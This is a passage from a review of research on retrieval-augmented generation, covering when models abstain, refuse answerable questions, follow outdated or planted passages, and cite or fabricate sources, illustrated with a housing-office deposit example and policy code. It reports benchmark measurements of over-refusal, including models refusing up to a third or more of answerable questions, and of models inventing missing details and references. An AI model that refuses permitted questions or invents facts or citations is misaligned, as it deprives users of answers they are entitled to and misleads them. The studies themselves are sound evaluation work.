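Joren and colleagues found that the leading models of 2024 abstained less readily when given passages that lacked the answer than when given no passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and on 52% with them. The share fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that any context may make a model more confident.

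These figures cover all questions, including those the passages answered, so part of the fall is an intended effect of retrieval. Chen and colleagues quote a more worrying result from the same research, where the rate of wrong answers rose from 10.2% without context to 66.1% with insufficient context.

Newer evidence points the other way. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft, using a collection of pages from the game's wiki as they stood on 31 March 2025. The collection contained the answers to 700 questions. The other 300 were unanswerable from it because they concerned features documented only on later pages. One of these asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides, and the search returned pages on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. The models could use their own knowledge as well as the retrieved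 passages. Thirteen models ran both with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, making 40 configurations in total.

| Condition | Unanswerable questions: model admits it lacks the answer | Answerable questions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search, five passages | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches at the model's request | 46.4% | 69.3% |

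A single search significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations. This doesn't refute the 2024 result, because Thakur and colleagues counted abstentions only on unanswerable questions, while Joren and colleagues counted them on all questions. But it shows that passages can help a model abstain when it should.

Thakur and colleagues also scored more strictly than most, counting a reply as an abstention only if the model acknowledged that it lacked the information. Qwen3 32B instead replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would therefore provide 0 points, when it actually provides 4. Thakur and colleagues call this a "premise denial". In the housing office, the equivalent would be telling the tenant that no rule on interest exists when the collection just doesn't contain one. A tenant who believes this has no reason to look further, so the reply does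 more harm than "I don't know".

Letting the model search again undid part of the benefit. Correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations, and accuracy rose by less than one point. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube, but after further searches it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. Adding both query rewriting and reranking to the search also lowered correct abstention in all 12 models tested. More searching may lower correct abstention because it finds more passages that are related to the question but don't answer it. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra passages from the effect of the prompts asking the model whether to continue.

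### What is known about the newest models

Larger models answered more accurately in Thakur and colleagues' test, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention. The closed models they tested appear to be small versions, such as GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3 Flash, so the test doesn't establish how the best models behave. *The RAT* (2026) reports somewhat more favorable results for open models. Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 abstained far more often when retrieval had failed than when it had succeeded, and they rarely abstained needlessly. A third model, Apertus, distinguished the two situations less clearly.

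No published test seems to cover how the strongest models of late 2026 respond when they are given insufficient passages and instructed to abstain. The nearest evidence is a multiple-choice test by Wilcox and colleagues, which included Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. For each of 194 questions from Arctic research, the models received a list of answers and the option to abstain, but no passages.

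When the right answer was on the list, ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0% of the time and ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never did. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by 11.1 percentage points for Astra and 10.8 for Fable 5.1. The other six models showed no significant change. Abstaining on an obscure finding about sea ice may be honest, so these rates are weak evidence of how a model would treat a question whose answer is in the text it was given. They do suggest that an operator who switches models and keeps the same instruction could get a very different answer rate.

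### Refusing too much

The instruction also causes false refusals. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) measured how many in *LIT-RAGBench*. They wrote 54 answerable questions about fictional companies and products, so that models could not answer from memory. They then made an unanswerable version of each question by removing the relevant documents, and added six questions with contradictory or incomplete documents. They prompted 15 models to answer from the context and to state that they could not answer if it lacked the evidence. The test is in Japanese, with an English translation.

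| Model | Correct abstention, English | False refusals, English | False refusals, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.7% | 37.0% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5 | 93.3% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3% | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86.7% | 1.9% | 3.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate of correct abstention and also the highest average rate of false refusals, 25.9% across English and Japanese. It refused 20 of the 54 answerable questions in English and 8 of the same 54 in Japanese. GPT-5 abstained correctly almost as often and made far fewer false refusals, so a high rate of correct abstention does not require this many false refusals.

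All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and a single question changes a rate by almost two percentage points. Most of the unanswerable cases are also easy, because the researchers removed all the relevant documents. Models often abstained when a large table was split across passages and the pieces arrived out of order, even though all the data was there. This cause of false refusals may be familiar to many operators.

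Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, made the evidence defective in subtler ways. They took questions that strong models could answer and had other models alter the question or the passages, using 176 methods in six categories:

- an ambiguity
- a contradiction
- a missing fact
- a false premise
- the wrong level of detail
- a request for an opinion that facts can't settle

Each alteration came in three strengths. A competent model should still answer at the lowest strength and refuse at the other two. The alterations produced 1,600 cases with short answers from a single document and 1,506 that required several documents. More than 30 models had to answer or return a code for the type of defect.

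Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy with a single document, at 73.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the best with several, at 47.4%. These figures understate how often models refused when they should have, because a refusal with the wrong code counts as an error. Models often used the code for missing information when the problem was something else. A housing office that only wants to avoid invented answers may not mind a wrong code, but one that searches again for a missing fact and calls a lawyer about a contradiction would need the right one.

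GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the defective single-document cases, but it wrongly refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. The answerable cases contained a slight, resolvable flaw, so ordinary questions would probably produce fewer false refusals. Models that missed fewer refusals tended to make more false ones (r = −0.78). Missing information was the easiest defect to recognize, which is encouraging because the instruction targets that defect.

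### Whether reasoning helps

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that training models to reason before they answer made them worse at abstaining. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much medicine to give a dog whose weight the user hasn't stated. The tests had no retrieval step, although some datasets supply a passage with the question.

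On questions that called for abstention, two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing detail. The likely cause is that training rewarded correct final answers but not recognizing that a question had no answer. Model size had almost no effect on abstention.

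This result doesn't hold consistently in RAG. When Thakur and colleagues tested 13 models without retrieval, turning on thinking significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 and raised it in none. With retrieved passages, the effect varied by model. Muhamed and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens of extra reasoning, and its refusal accuracy changed by less than one point. An operator has to test the chosen model with thinking on and off.

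Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's question) describing when a model should abstain. It made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often without causing many more false refusals. They consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it helps models understand uncertainty any better.

### Questions that the passages cover only in part

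The instruction at the start of this section is flawed because it requires one decision about the whole question, and a better model would not fix that. Refusing the tenant's question would withhold the 30-day deadline, which the sources support, while answering it in full would include an unsupported claim about interest.

The loss grows with the number of parts. Suppose users ask three-part questions and the passages cover each part with 80% probability, independently of the others. All three parts are covered only 51% of the time (0.8³). If the system abstains unless every part is covered, it would refuse 49% of the questions and withhold 36% of the parts it could have answered.

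*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a small pilot study, used five three-part questions on subjects such as UK immigration and university admissions, and scored each part separately. Each question came with six versions of the reference material, which covered one, two or all three parts, making 30 cases. Some versions invited a false inference. For example, one stated that visa applicants pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same healthcare rights as the main applicant, but omitted what the surcharge buys. A reader could easily conclude that the whole family gets free healthcare.

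Two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B, answered every case five times. The default prompt included the material but no instructions for using it. The other prompt added an instruction to answer only from the material and to point out any part of the question the material did not cover. Claude Haiku 4.5 also acted as the judge.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5, default | With the instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, default | With the instruction |
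|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts with an unsupported addition | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts withheld | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

This is the strongest result for a prompt instruction in any of these studies. The instruction almost eliminated invented answers, and only the smaller model refused more questions it could have answered. However, the material was short and all relevant. A search that returns several related passages that don't answer the question would be a harder test.

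Most of the remaining errors were overstatements. For example, the material said that most programmes require a language score of 6.5, and a model replied that the score needed is 6.5. In the deposit case, a model could turn a passage on what a landlord *may* deduct into a statement about what the landlord *will* deduct.

These errors are also hard to count. When Mohammadi used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share of covered parts with an unsupported addition under the instruction rose from 2% to 17% for Haiku and from 8% to 19% for Llama. The rate of invented answers on uncovered parts stayed low, at 2% and 9%. He also hand-labelled 30 parts from the runs with the instruction, and agreed with the first judge on 20 and the second on 22. The study has only 30 cases from one author and one human labeller, so the smaller differences aren't credible, though the large effect of the instruction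 is.

The pilot also showed a problem for the gate before release. Mohammadi scored 20 responses with RAGAS faithfulness, a common measure of the share of statements that the context supports. None got full marks, not even the five he judged faultless, because the measure counted statements like "I don't have that information" as unsupported. A rule that blocks every unsupported sentence could block the half of the reply that tells the tenant the information is missing. The office's policy avoids this because the orchestrator adds the refusal message about interest separately from the model's draft.

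### Instruction, gate or training

Developers can also train a model to abstain. The simplest method, which Joren and colleagues tried, is to replace the answers to some training questions with "I don't know" and fine-tune the model on them. The resulting models gave more correct answers in many cases, but they still answered wrongly more often than they abstained.

Preference training, which shows a model pairs of replies and rewards the better one, looks more promising. Muhamed and colleagues compared versions of the OLMo 2 model and found that it raised refusal accuracy at every size, by a factor of 3.4 in the 7-billion-parameter version. But accuracy started very low, and the best version still reached only 19.3%.

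Thakur and colleagues tested three models trained specifically to abstain. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, abstained correctly on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 43.6% of answerable questions. All three reached about the same trade-off between these two rates as the best of the other models, so training had made them more cautious without making them much better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

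Chen and colleagues argue that training a model to refuse has a weakness. If training rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones, the model learns which questions it can answer from memory, whatever the passages contain. Developers also have to repeat the training for each new model, and later training can weaken its effect. A developer could address the first problem by showing the model the same question with and without the needed passage and rewarding it for abstaining only when the passage is missing. Chen and colleagues suggest that a score like RINSE could supply such a reward. Training is most attractive for an organization that runs its own model at high volume, because the trained model needs neither a long instruction nor a separate check.

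The main argument for a gate before generation is that it gives the operator more control. Joren and colleagues point out that a separate check lets an operator choose how strict to be and, unlike fine-tuning, can't damage the model's performance on other tasks. The operator can also log the check's score, calibrate its threshold, and keep both when the model changes. An operator can adjust an instruction only by rewording it and testing the result.

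Models can also follow instructions inconsistently. Mohammadi set the temperature to 0 in his earlier runs, which makes a model choose the most likely token each time. One case received the same verdict in 9 of 10 runs, but all three runs six days later gave the opposite answer.

A gate also has drawbacks. In Chen and colleagues' test, adding RINSE to the instruction prevented some false answers but caused more false refusals. A small scorer may also override a stronger model that interprets the passages more accurately. The instruction adds almost no overhead, can apply to each part of a question if the operator words it that way, and lets the model explain what is missing.

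The housing office should therefore start with the part-by-part instruction and test it on the office's own near-miss questions. A gate is worth its false refusals if the model invents an answer about interest in one test out of five. At one in five hundred, a gate may block more good answers than bad ones, and the office would need another reason to add it, such as a duty to show an auditor why the system answered.

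## When the retrieved passages are wrong

The rules so far deal mainly with missing evidence. The housing office's outdated leaflet instead gives a clear but wrong answer to the tenant's question about the deadline. If the search returns the leaflet without the current law, "45 days" passes both the coverage check before generation and a citation check before release, because both rely on the passages' content without testing whether it is true.

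Making these checks more accurate would not change the result. A rule that catches the error needs information from outside the passage, such as the model's own knowledge, the document's dates or other documents.

### Missing and misleading passages compared

GRAB-RAG, the benchmark that Setiawan built, measures how models respond to the same questions when the evidence is missing and when it is misleading. It draws 500 questions from Natural Questions, most of which need a single fact, and 500 from HotpotQA. Each question comes with five passages, in up to four versions:

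- **Supportive:** all five are passages that support the right answer, with repeats where a question has only one or two.
- **Degraded:** three support the answer, and two are related but don't contain it.
- **Missing:** all five are related but don't contain the answer.
- **Misleading:** one supports a wrong answer, and the other four don't contain an answer.

Software makes a misleading passage by replacing the right answer with a wrong one of the same type. For a question about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", it changes "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer", and the passage still reads naturally. This worked for 532 of the 1,000 questions.

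Setiawan tested five abstention policies on Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The first policy is an instruction to answer only from the passages, with no mention of abstaining. The second adds an instruction to abstain if the passages are insufficient, and the third also adds step-by-step reasoning about whether they suffice. The last two add a check to the second policy. The table shows the share of questions answered, averaged over the models and datasets.

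| Policy | Misleading passages | Supportive passages | Degraded passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention rule | 58.2% | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | 79.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 76.0% |
| Conflict check | 13.3% | 33.4% | 32.9% |
| Entailment check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 41.3% |

The instruction that almost eliminated answers when evidence was missing was less effective when the passages were misleading, and the models still answered 41.6% of those questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were right. Reasoning helped little, probably because the prompt tells the model to consider whether the passages contain enough information, and the misleading passages do.

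The results behind these averages differ widely between the datasets. With the instruction, Llama answered 74.3% of the misleading cases from Natural Questions and 27.9% of those from HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that changing a name in a multi-step question often breaks the link between two facts. If so, the models detected inconsistencies in the passages, which would not help with a leaflet that is consistent throughout.

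The benchmark is severe because it counts every answer to a misleading case as an error, even a correct one. Without passages, the models could answer only 12% of these questions correctly, so they usually had no way to recognise the false answer. The result therefore reflects the models' lack of information more than the wording of the instruction.

### Checking an answer against the model's memory

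The conflict check and the entailment check both use what the model learned in training as a second source. Both need a draft answer, so they run at the gate before release.

In the conflict check, the model first answers from the passages. If it abstains, the system abstains. The model also answers without the passages and gives its confidence from 0 to 100. If it abstains this time, or its confidence is below 50, the system releases the first answer. Otherwise, software compares the two answers by F1, a measure of how many words they share. The system releases the answer from the passages if F1 is at least 0.8 and abstains if it is lower.

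The entailment check differs only in the last step. An entailment model compares each passage with a statement of the form "The answer to this question is X", where X is the answer from memory. The system abstains if any passage contradicts the statement.

Both checks block many correct answers. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions retrieve misleading passages and the other 950 retrieve supportive ones. At the rates in the table, either check would prevent about 14 answers based on misleading passages that the instruction alone would have allowed. The conflict check would also withhold about 436 answers based on supportive passages, and the entailment check about 234. Some of those would have been wrong anyway, but among questions that the models had answered correctly with the instruction alone, the conflict check refused 49.8% and the entailment check 31.0%.

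The main reason is that the model's memory is a poor reference. Setiawan showed this with Llama on Natural Questions by giving the entailment check the true answer instead of the remembered one. False refusals with supportive passages fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the answer rate with misleading passages barely changed (7.4% and 6.9%). With degraded passages, however, false refusals fell only from 63.9% to 58.3%. The entailment model may classify some related passages as contradictions even when they don't address the question.

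The conflict check also needs an answer from the model's memory to compare with the passage. Without passages, Phi abstained on 95% of the HotpotQA questions, so the check had almost nothing to compare and lowered Phi's answer rate on misleading cases only from 13.6% to 13.0%. If the answer from memory is the same wrong answer that the passage gives, both checks let it through.

This is a particular problem for the housing office. If the model was trained before the deadline changed from 45 to 30 days, it will have learned 45. The conflict check would then block the correct answer, based on the current law, and release the one based on the outdated leaflet. Operators use retrieval largely to supply facts that are missing from a model's training data or outdated there, and comparing answers with what the model learned is least reliable for those facts.

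Setiawan presents the two checks as diagnostic baselines and advises against using them as they stand. The models were small and ran in compressed 4-bit form. The questions were in English with short factual answers, and each misleading set contained one planted passage and none that contradicted it. Of 200 sampled altered passages, 13% were clearly incoherent, but excluding them did not weaken the result.

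### Real outdated documents

Planted errors are artificial, but genuine documents can mislead stronger models too. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had changed. They counted a failure only if a model answered correctly without retrieval but incorrectly when given the old guidance.

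When given the document without an instruction to trust it, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model abandoned 37%. These figures rose to 66% and 75% when the models were told to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge. Telling a model to answer only from the passages is a similar instruction, though Ahmed and colleagues did not test that wording. A rule meant to prevent unsupported claims may therefore make outdated passages more harmful.

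A single outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers, although the prompt apparently included an instruction to follow the document. The models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials, so they used retrieved evidence readily whether or not it still applied.

### Citations inside the input

An operator might name each passage's source to help the model decide what to believe. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested how a citation attached to a claim changes a model's response. They paired true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, and also presented every claim without a citation. Each citation gave an author, a publication and a year. They tested seven models and used another model to judge the responses.

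A fabricated citation raised every model's error rate on true claims, with increases ranging from 3.2 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 22.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Real citations also raised error rates on true claims in six of the seven models.

The effect of a fabricated citation on false claims varied by model. It lowered error rates by 6.5 to 13.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, but these three also had the largest increases in errors on true claims, between 15.0 and 22.3 points. The citation seems to have made them reject more claims of both kinds without helping them tell true from false. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini accepted false claims more often, by up to 4.6 points, and DeepSeek showed no clear change.

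Khurana and colleagues say every model did worst on true claims with fabricated citations. Their figures don't support this for Gemma 3 4B, which had an error rate of 24% on those claims and 42% on false claims with no citation. The judge also gave only a yes-or-no verdict, so the score may not distinguish a model that denied a true claim from one that only questioned the fabricated citation.

The models were given references without the source text, so this is indirect evidence about RAG. But it suggests that a label such as "official city leaflet" could shift a model's answers in ways the operator doesn't expect. The prestige of the publication made no consistent difference, which is another reason to have software rather than the model determine which sources count.

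### Approved collections

The simplest rule about sources limits the search to approved documents before generation, so the model never receives anything else. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, compared this rule with open web search for an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union. The system answered 287 questions both ways, and five reviewers with a background in the subject assessed most of the answers.

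Reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers and 6% of the answers from the approved collection. This comparison favours the collection, because reviewers could mark its articles only as outdated, but could mark web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The system addressed 48.5% of questions when using the collection and 91.5% when using the web. When the collection had too little material, the system usually reported this. Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers found no significant difference in factual accuracy.

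The study therefore supports using approved collections to get better sources, but not to get more accurate answers. Approval also does not keep a document current. Experts wrote the collection's articles between 2011 and 2013, and the housing office presumably approved its 45-day leaflet too.

An operator who wants to limit citations to trusted websites should enforce that limit in the search. Einarsson and colleagues listed trusted websites in the prompt for web search, but this raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to only 21%.

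### Validity dates and document versions

Similarity search is particularly bad at separating versions of a document. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the deadline. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives the example of a programmer who asks how stable a function is in Node.js 15.14.0. Ordinary search also returns passages about versions 14.21.3 and 16.20.2, and the one about 16.20.2 marks the function as deprecated.

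A rule that prefers the newest document also needs the period in which each statement applies. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) describes a trial over a doctor's negligence, where the relevant medical knowledge is what was valid when the doctor acted. Publication dates can also mislead, because a document from 2018 may state a fact that stays true until 2022, while one from 2023 may discuss events of 2020 (*NuggetIndex*, 2026).

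The housing office could add such a rule to its policy, for use at the gate before generation:

```rego
# Keep only passages that applied on the date in question
applicable contains passage.id if {
    some passage in input.passages
    passage.valid_from <= input.fact_date
    input.fact_date < passage.valid_until
}
```

Here `fact_date` is the day the tenant moved out, assuming the law of that day governs the deposit. If the 45-day rule ended on 1 July 2021, the orchestrator drops the leaflet for a tenant who moved out in 2026 but keeps it for one who moved out in 2020. The dates need a format like "2021-07-01", so that alphabetical order matches chronological order. A law still in force needs a distant end date, because the rule excludes any passage with a missing date. Excluding such passages is the safe default, but it will cause false refusals until someone has dated the whole collection.

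Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested a filter of this type on 312 questions about German statutes. The filter extracts the date from the question and searches only the versions of the statutes in force on that date. In one question, a tenant emails an objection to a notice of termination in February 2025. The objection is valid because the law had accepted email since 1 January; before then it required a signed letter. The table shows the share of answers with a fully correct conclusion for questions that depend on a single provision. A range in the last column means that the two search methods they tried had different results.

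| The answer depends on | Model | No retrieval | Web search | Statutes filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A change after the model's training | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% |
| A change after the model's training | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.3% | 63.5% | 83.5–87.0% |
| An earlier version of the law | ChatGPT-5.2 | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% |
| An earlier version of the law | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4% | 63.7% | 78.8–81.4% |
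| An earlier version of the law | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 39.8% | 44.2–50.4% |

This is the strongest evidence for any of the source rules, but it doesn't isolate the filter's effect. The filtered systems also searched a clean collection of statutes, which would have helped even without the date filter. Prior and colleagues report that accuracy dropped substantially on a subset of the questions when they removed the filter, but they give no figures. Their questions also state exact dates, while a real tenant might write "last spring", and the system would then have to ask for the date.

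Some evidence also supports a version rule. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings* reports that *VersionRAG*, which records how each document's versions relate, answered 90% of questions correctly on a benchmark about changing documents, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG.

Softer uses of dates, such as ranking by recency, help less. When Ahmed and colleagues reordered search results by both relevance and recency, the share of correct answers that were overturned fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The gain was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could favour outdated documents. In another test, they kept the old document in the prompt and changed only the date of the question, so that the same guidance was valid in one case and superseded in the other. Models changed their answers only modestly. When the prompt stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly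 in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in at least 47. Smaller models improved less. An operator who can't remove old documents should therefore tell the model when their guidance stopped applying, since a publication date does little.

### Agreement between passages

If the search returns both the leaflet and the current law, the orchestrator can detect the conflict. One way to resolve it is a weighted vote. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) estimates each source's reliability by checking it against the others, then gives more reliable sources more weight. With invented weights of 0.95 for the law and 0.3 for each leaflet, the law outweighs three leaflets (0.9) but not four (1.2).

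Such a vote assumes that the sources are independent. Four leaflets copied from the same old text are one piece of evidence, but checking them against one another would make them all look reliable. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from a commercial search assistant, all of which had already passed a correctness test. In 33.2% of them, the assistant cited several web pages that traced back to the same origin, and in another 12.5% it ignored a conflict between its sources. A small model that Zhao and colleagues trained to judge independence and the handling of conflicts matched the reference label in 83.9% of test cases, so an operator could use such a model as a scored rule before release. However, they did not measure how many wrong answers a requirement for two independent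 sources would prevent.

Leaving the model to resolve the conflict is risky because repetition influences its choice. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations. Most models favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. When the same social media post appeared twice, the preference reversed, even though the second copy added no evidence. An instruction to ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't remove it. Most models also didn't abstain when given the option. When the sources were named, nine of the 13 gave "Can't be answered" an average probability of about 12% or less.

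The orchestrator should therefore remove duplicate passages before generation, including near-copies where it can find them. If passages that are all in force still disagree, the housing office can write down which type of document prevails, for example that a statute overrides a leaflet. This ranking is an exact rule, but software needs a model to recognise that two passages conflict. Where the ranking doesn't settle the conflict, the system can show the tenant both statements with their sources, without choosing between them.

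## Requiring a citation for every sentence

Forced citation requires every factual sentence to name the passage that supports it, so the tenant can see which source an answer rests on. The deposit policy enforces this rule at the gate before release. A policy engine cannot write citations, so either the model produces them as it writes or other software attaches them afterwards. This choice affects how many answers pass the gate.

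### Five ways to get a citation

The weakest method is a prompt instruction, such as "after each sentence, give the ID of the passage that supports it". For the tenant's question, a model might reply:

> The landlord has 30 days to return the deposit (law-4). No interest is owed.

Models often leave sentences uncited even when asked to cite their sources. In *GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o was asked for citations and given an example to follow, but it left 25.8% of sentences uncited on one set of questions and 40% on another. Models can also cite passage numbers that don't exist. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) suggest in *C2-Cite* that this happens because models learn in training to treat a bracketed number as a generic placeholder, only weakly linked to the text it refers to.

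An output format with a citation field for each sentence makes omissions easy to detect:

```json
[
  {"text": "The landlord has 30 days to return the deposit.", "cites": "law-4"},
  {"text": "The landlord does not owe interest.", "cites": "law-2"}
]
```

The lookup in the deposit policy catches empty fields and unknown IDs, but it would accept the second sentence here, even though law-2 only caps the deposit at one month's rent. If the format requires an ID, a model that has written an unsupported sentence must cite an irrelevant source. The format should allow an empty value so that the gate can block the sentence.

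A stricter format also requires a verbatim quotation:

```json
{"text": "The landlord has 30 days to return the deposit.",
 "cites": "law-4",
 "quote": "The landlord must return the deposit within 30 days"}
```

The gate before release can check the quotation with an exact rule, which the office would add as a condition for `release`:

```rego
# Every sentence quotes the passage it cites
quotes_valid if {
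    every sentence in input.draft {
        count(sentence.quote) >= 20
        some passage in input.passages
        passage.id == sentence.cites
        contains(passage.text, sentence.quote)
    }
}
```

An empty quotation would pass without the 20-character minimum, because every text contains the empty string. A quotation also saves the tenant from searching a long passage. But the claim about interest could still pass with an accurate quotation about the one-month cap.

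Constrained decoding stops the model from writing an invalid citation. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The software sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero, and the model continues with one of the rest. The tenant's draft could continue only with law-4, damage, law-2 or complaints in the citation field, and only with words that come next in the chosen passage in the quotation. The finished answer looks like the one above. Because this method requires control over how the model picks tokens, the operator has to run the model itself or use a provider that supports such constraints.

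The last method attaches citations after the draft. For example, the model writes "The landlord has 30 days to return the deposit. The landlord does not owe interest." A second step compares each sentence with the passages and attaches law-4 to the first. It might attach law-2 to the second, because the search always returns a passage, even if none supports the sentence. This step needs a way to report that no passage matches, and the orchestrator must then withhold the sentence.

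### References from memory and from a closed list

These methods all depend on a list of passages that the orchestrator already has. Without one, asking for citations can make an answer less reliable. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten commercial models, without retrieval, for references in four academic fields and looked up the 69,557 results in three scholarly databases. The share he could not confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

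Naser also gave the models the same topics without asking for references, and his software found no formal citations in 3,030 responses. Asking for references therefore seems to trigger the fabrication. However, the software used stricter criteria for these responses, so it would have missed an informal mention of a paper.

The headline rates overstate how much the models invented. Of the unconfirmed references, 58.3% closely resembled a database entry and were probably real papers. Only 6% resembled nothing in the databases, and most of the others were distorted versions of real titles. Counting the probable matches as real lowers the rates to between 9.3% and 23.8%.

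Checking the format of a reference would not catch these errors. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) tested four models without retrieval under five kinds of prompt. When the prompt limited references to a certain period, the researchers could verify a much smaller share of them, but the models still followed the requested format and cited as much as before.

Software can detect an invented source with a single lookup if the passage IDs form a closed list. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) describes an assistant whose software rejects any citation missing from the current session's table of evidence. The assistant produced fewer fabricated references than a plain GPT model. Its answers also contradicted the reference answers less often (3% against 20%), but it repeatedly checks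 its own coverage before answering, so the citation rule can't explain the whole difference. The lookup in the housing office's policy protects against invented sources in the same way.

### What strict quotation costs

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) tests how strictly software should enforce quotations. Its framework, FullCite, requires a document ID and a verbatim quotation after every claim. The paper tests three versions of FullCite with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B.

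The first version only instructs the model. The second uses constrained decoding and starts again if the output breaks the format, up to three times. If every attempt fails, the system replies that it cannot answer from the documents. The third version lets the model write freely and then repairs quotations that are nearly right. (The paper calls this "posthoc", but the model still chooses the source while writing.)

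The questions come from BioASQ, which is biomedical, ExpertQA, which covers 32 fields, and ASQA, which has factual questions with Wikipedia passages.

| | Instruction only | Repaired quotations | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation rate on yes/no questions, BioASQ | 35.6% | 91.5% | 90.4% |
| Citation rate on yes/no questions, ExpertQA | 52.5% | 74.9% | 73.4% |
| Refusals, BioASQ | 0.0% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
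| Refusals, ExpertQA | 0.1% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Refusals, ASQA | 0.2% | 41.7% | 56.6% |

Yes/no questions had the lowest citation rates in every dataset and version. The models tended to begin with a bare "yes" or "no" and cite a source only a sentence or two later. The office should therefore test yes/no questions, such as "Does my landlord owe interest?", separately.

Enforcement raised the citation rate but caused many refusals, especially on ASQA. Yeginbergen and colleagues suggest that some of the documents contained no explicit evidence to quote. One of their examples pairs a question about where the film *Three Billboards Outside Ebbing, Missouri* was made with a passage that only describes the film and its plot, so refusing is correct. But they had already removed about 350 ASQA examples for lacking explicit evidence, so many of the refusals on the remaining examples were probably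 false.

Enforcement also made some answers less accurate. On BioASQ's yes/no questions, macro-F1 was 81.8 with the instruction alone, 69.5 with repaired quotations and 63.9 with constrained decoding. Yeginbergen and colleagues call the 81.8 an artefact because many of those answers had no citation. An uncited answer is a failure if the office promises sources. But leaving out a citation doesn't make a "yes" more likely to be right, so enforcement leaves a user who mainly wants the correct answer worse off. Refusals were too rare on this dataset to explain the whole drop.

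A verbatim quotation can also come from the wrong part of a document. With Qwen3-8B on BioASQ, repair raised the overlap between the quotations and the marked evidence from 6.2 to 24.2 out of 100, while with Gemma the overlap fell from 28.8 to 20.9. Enforcement made the quotations exact in both cases, but the models still often quoted text other than the marked evidence.

The models also cited the first documents in the prompt most often. BioASQ questions came with five relevant documents, and 81.8% of citations pointed to the first two, compared with the 40% expected from an even spread. Neither form of enforcement changed that share much (82.3% and 83.9%). Those citations may still have been correct, but the models made little use of the other three documents. An outdated leaflet that gets past the date filter and ranks first is therefore likely to be cited.

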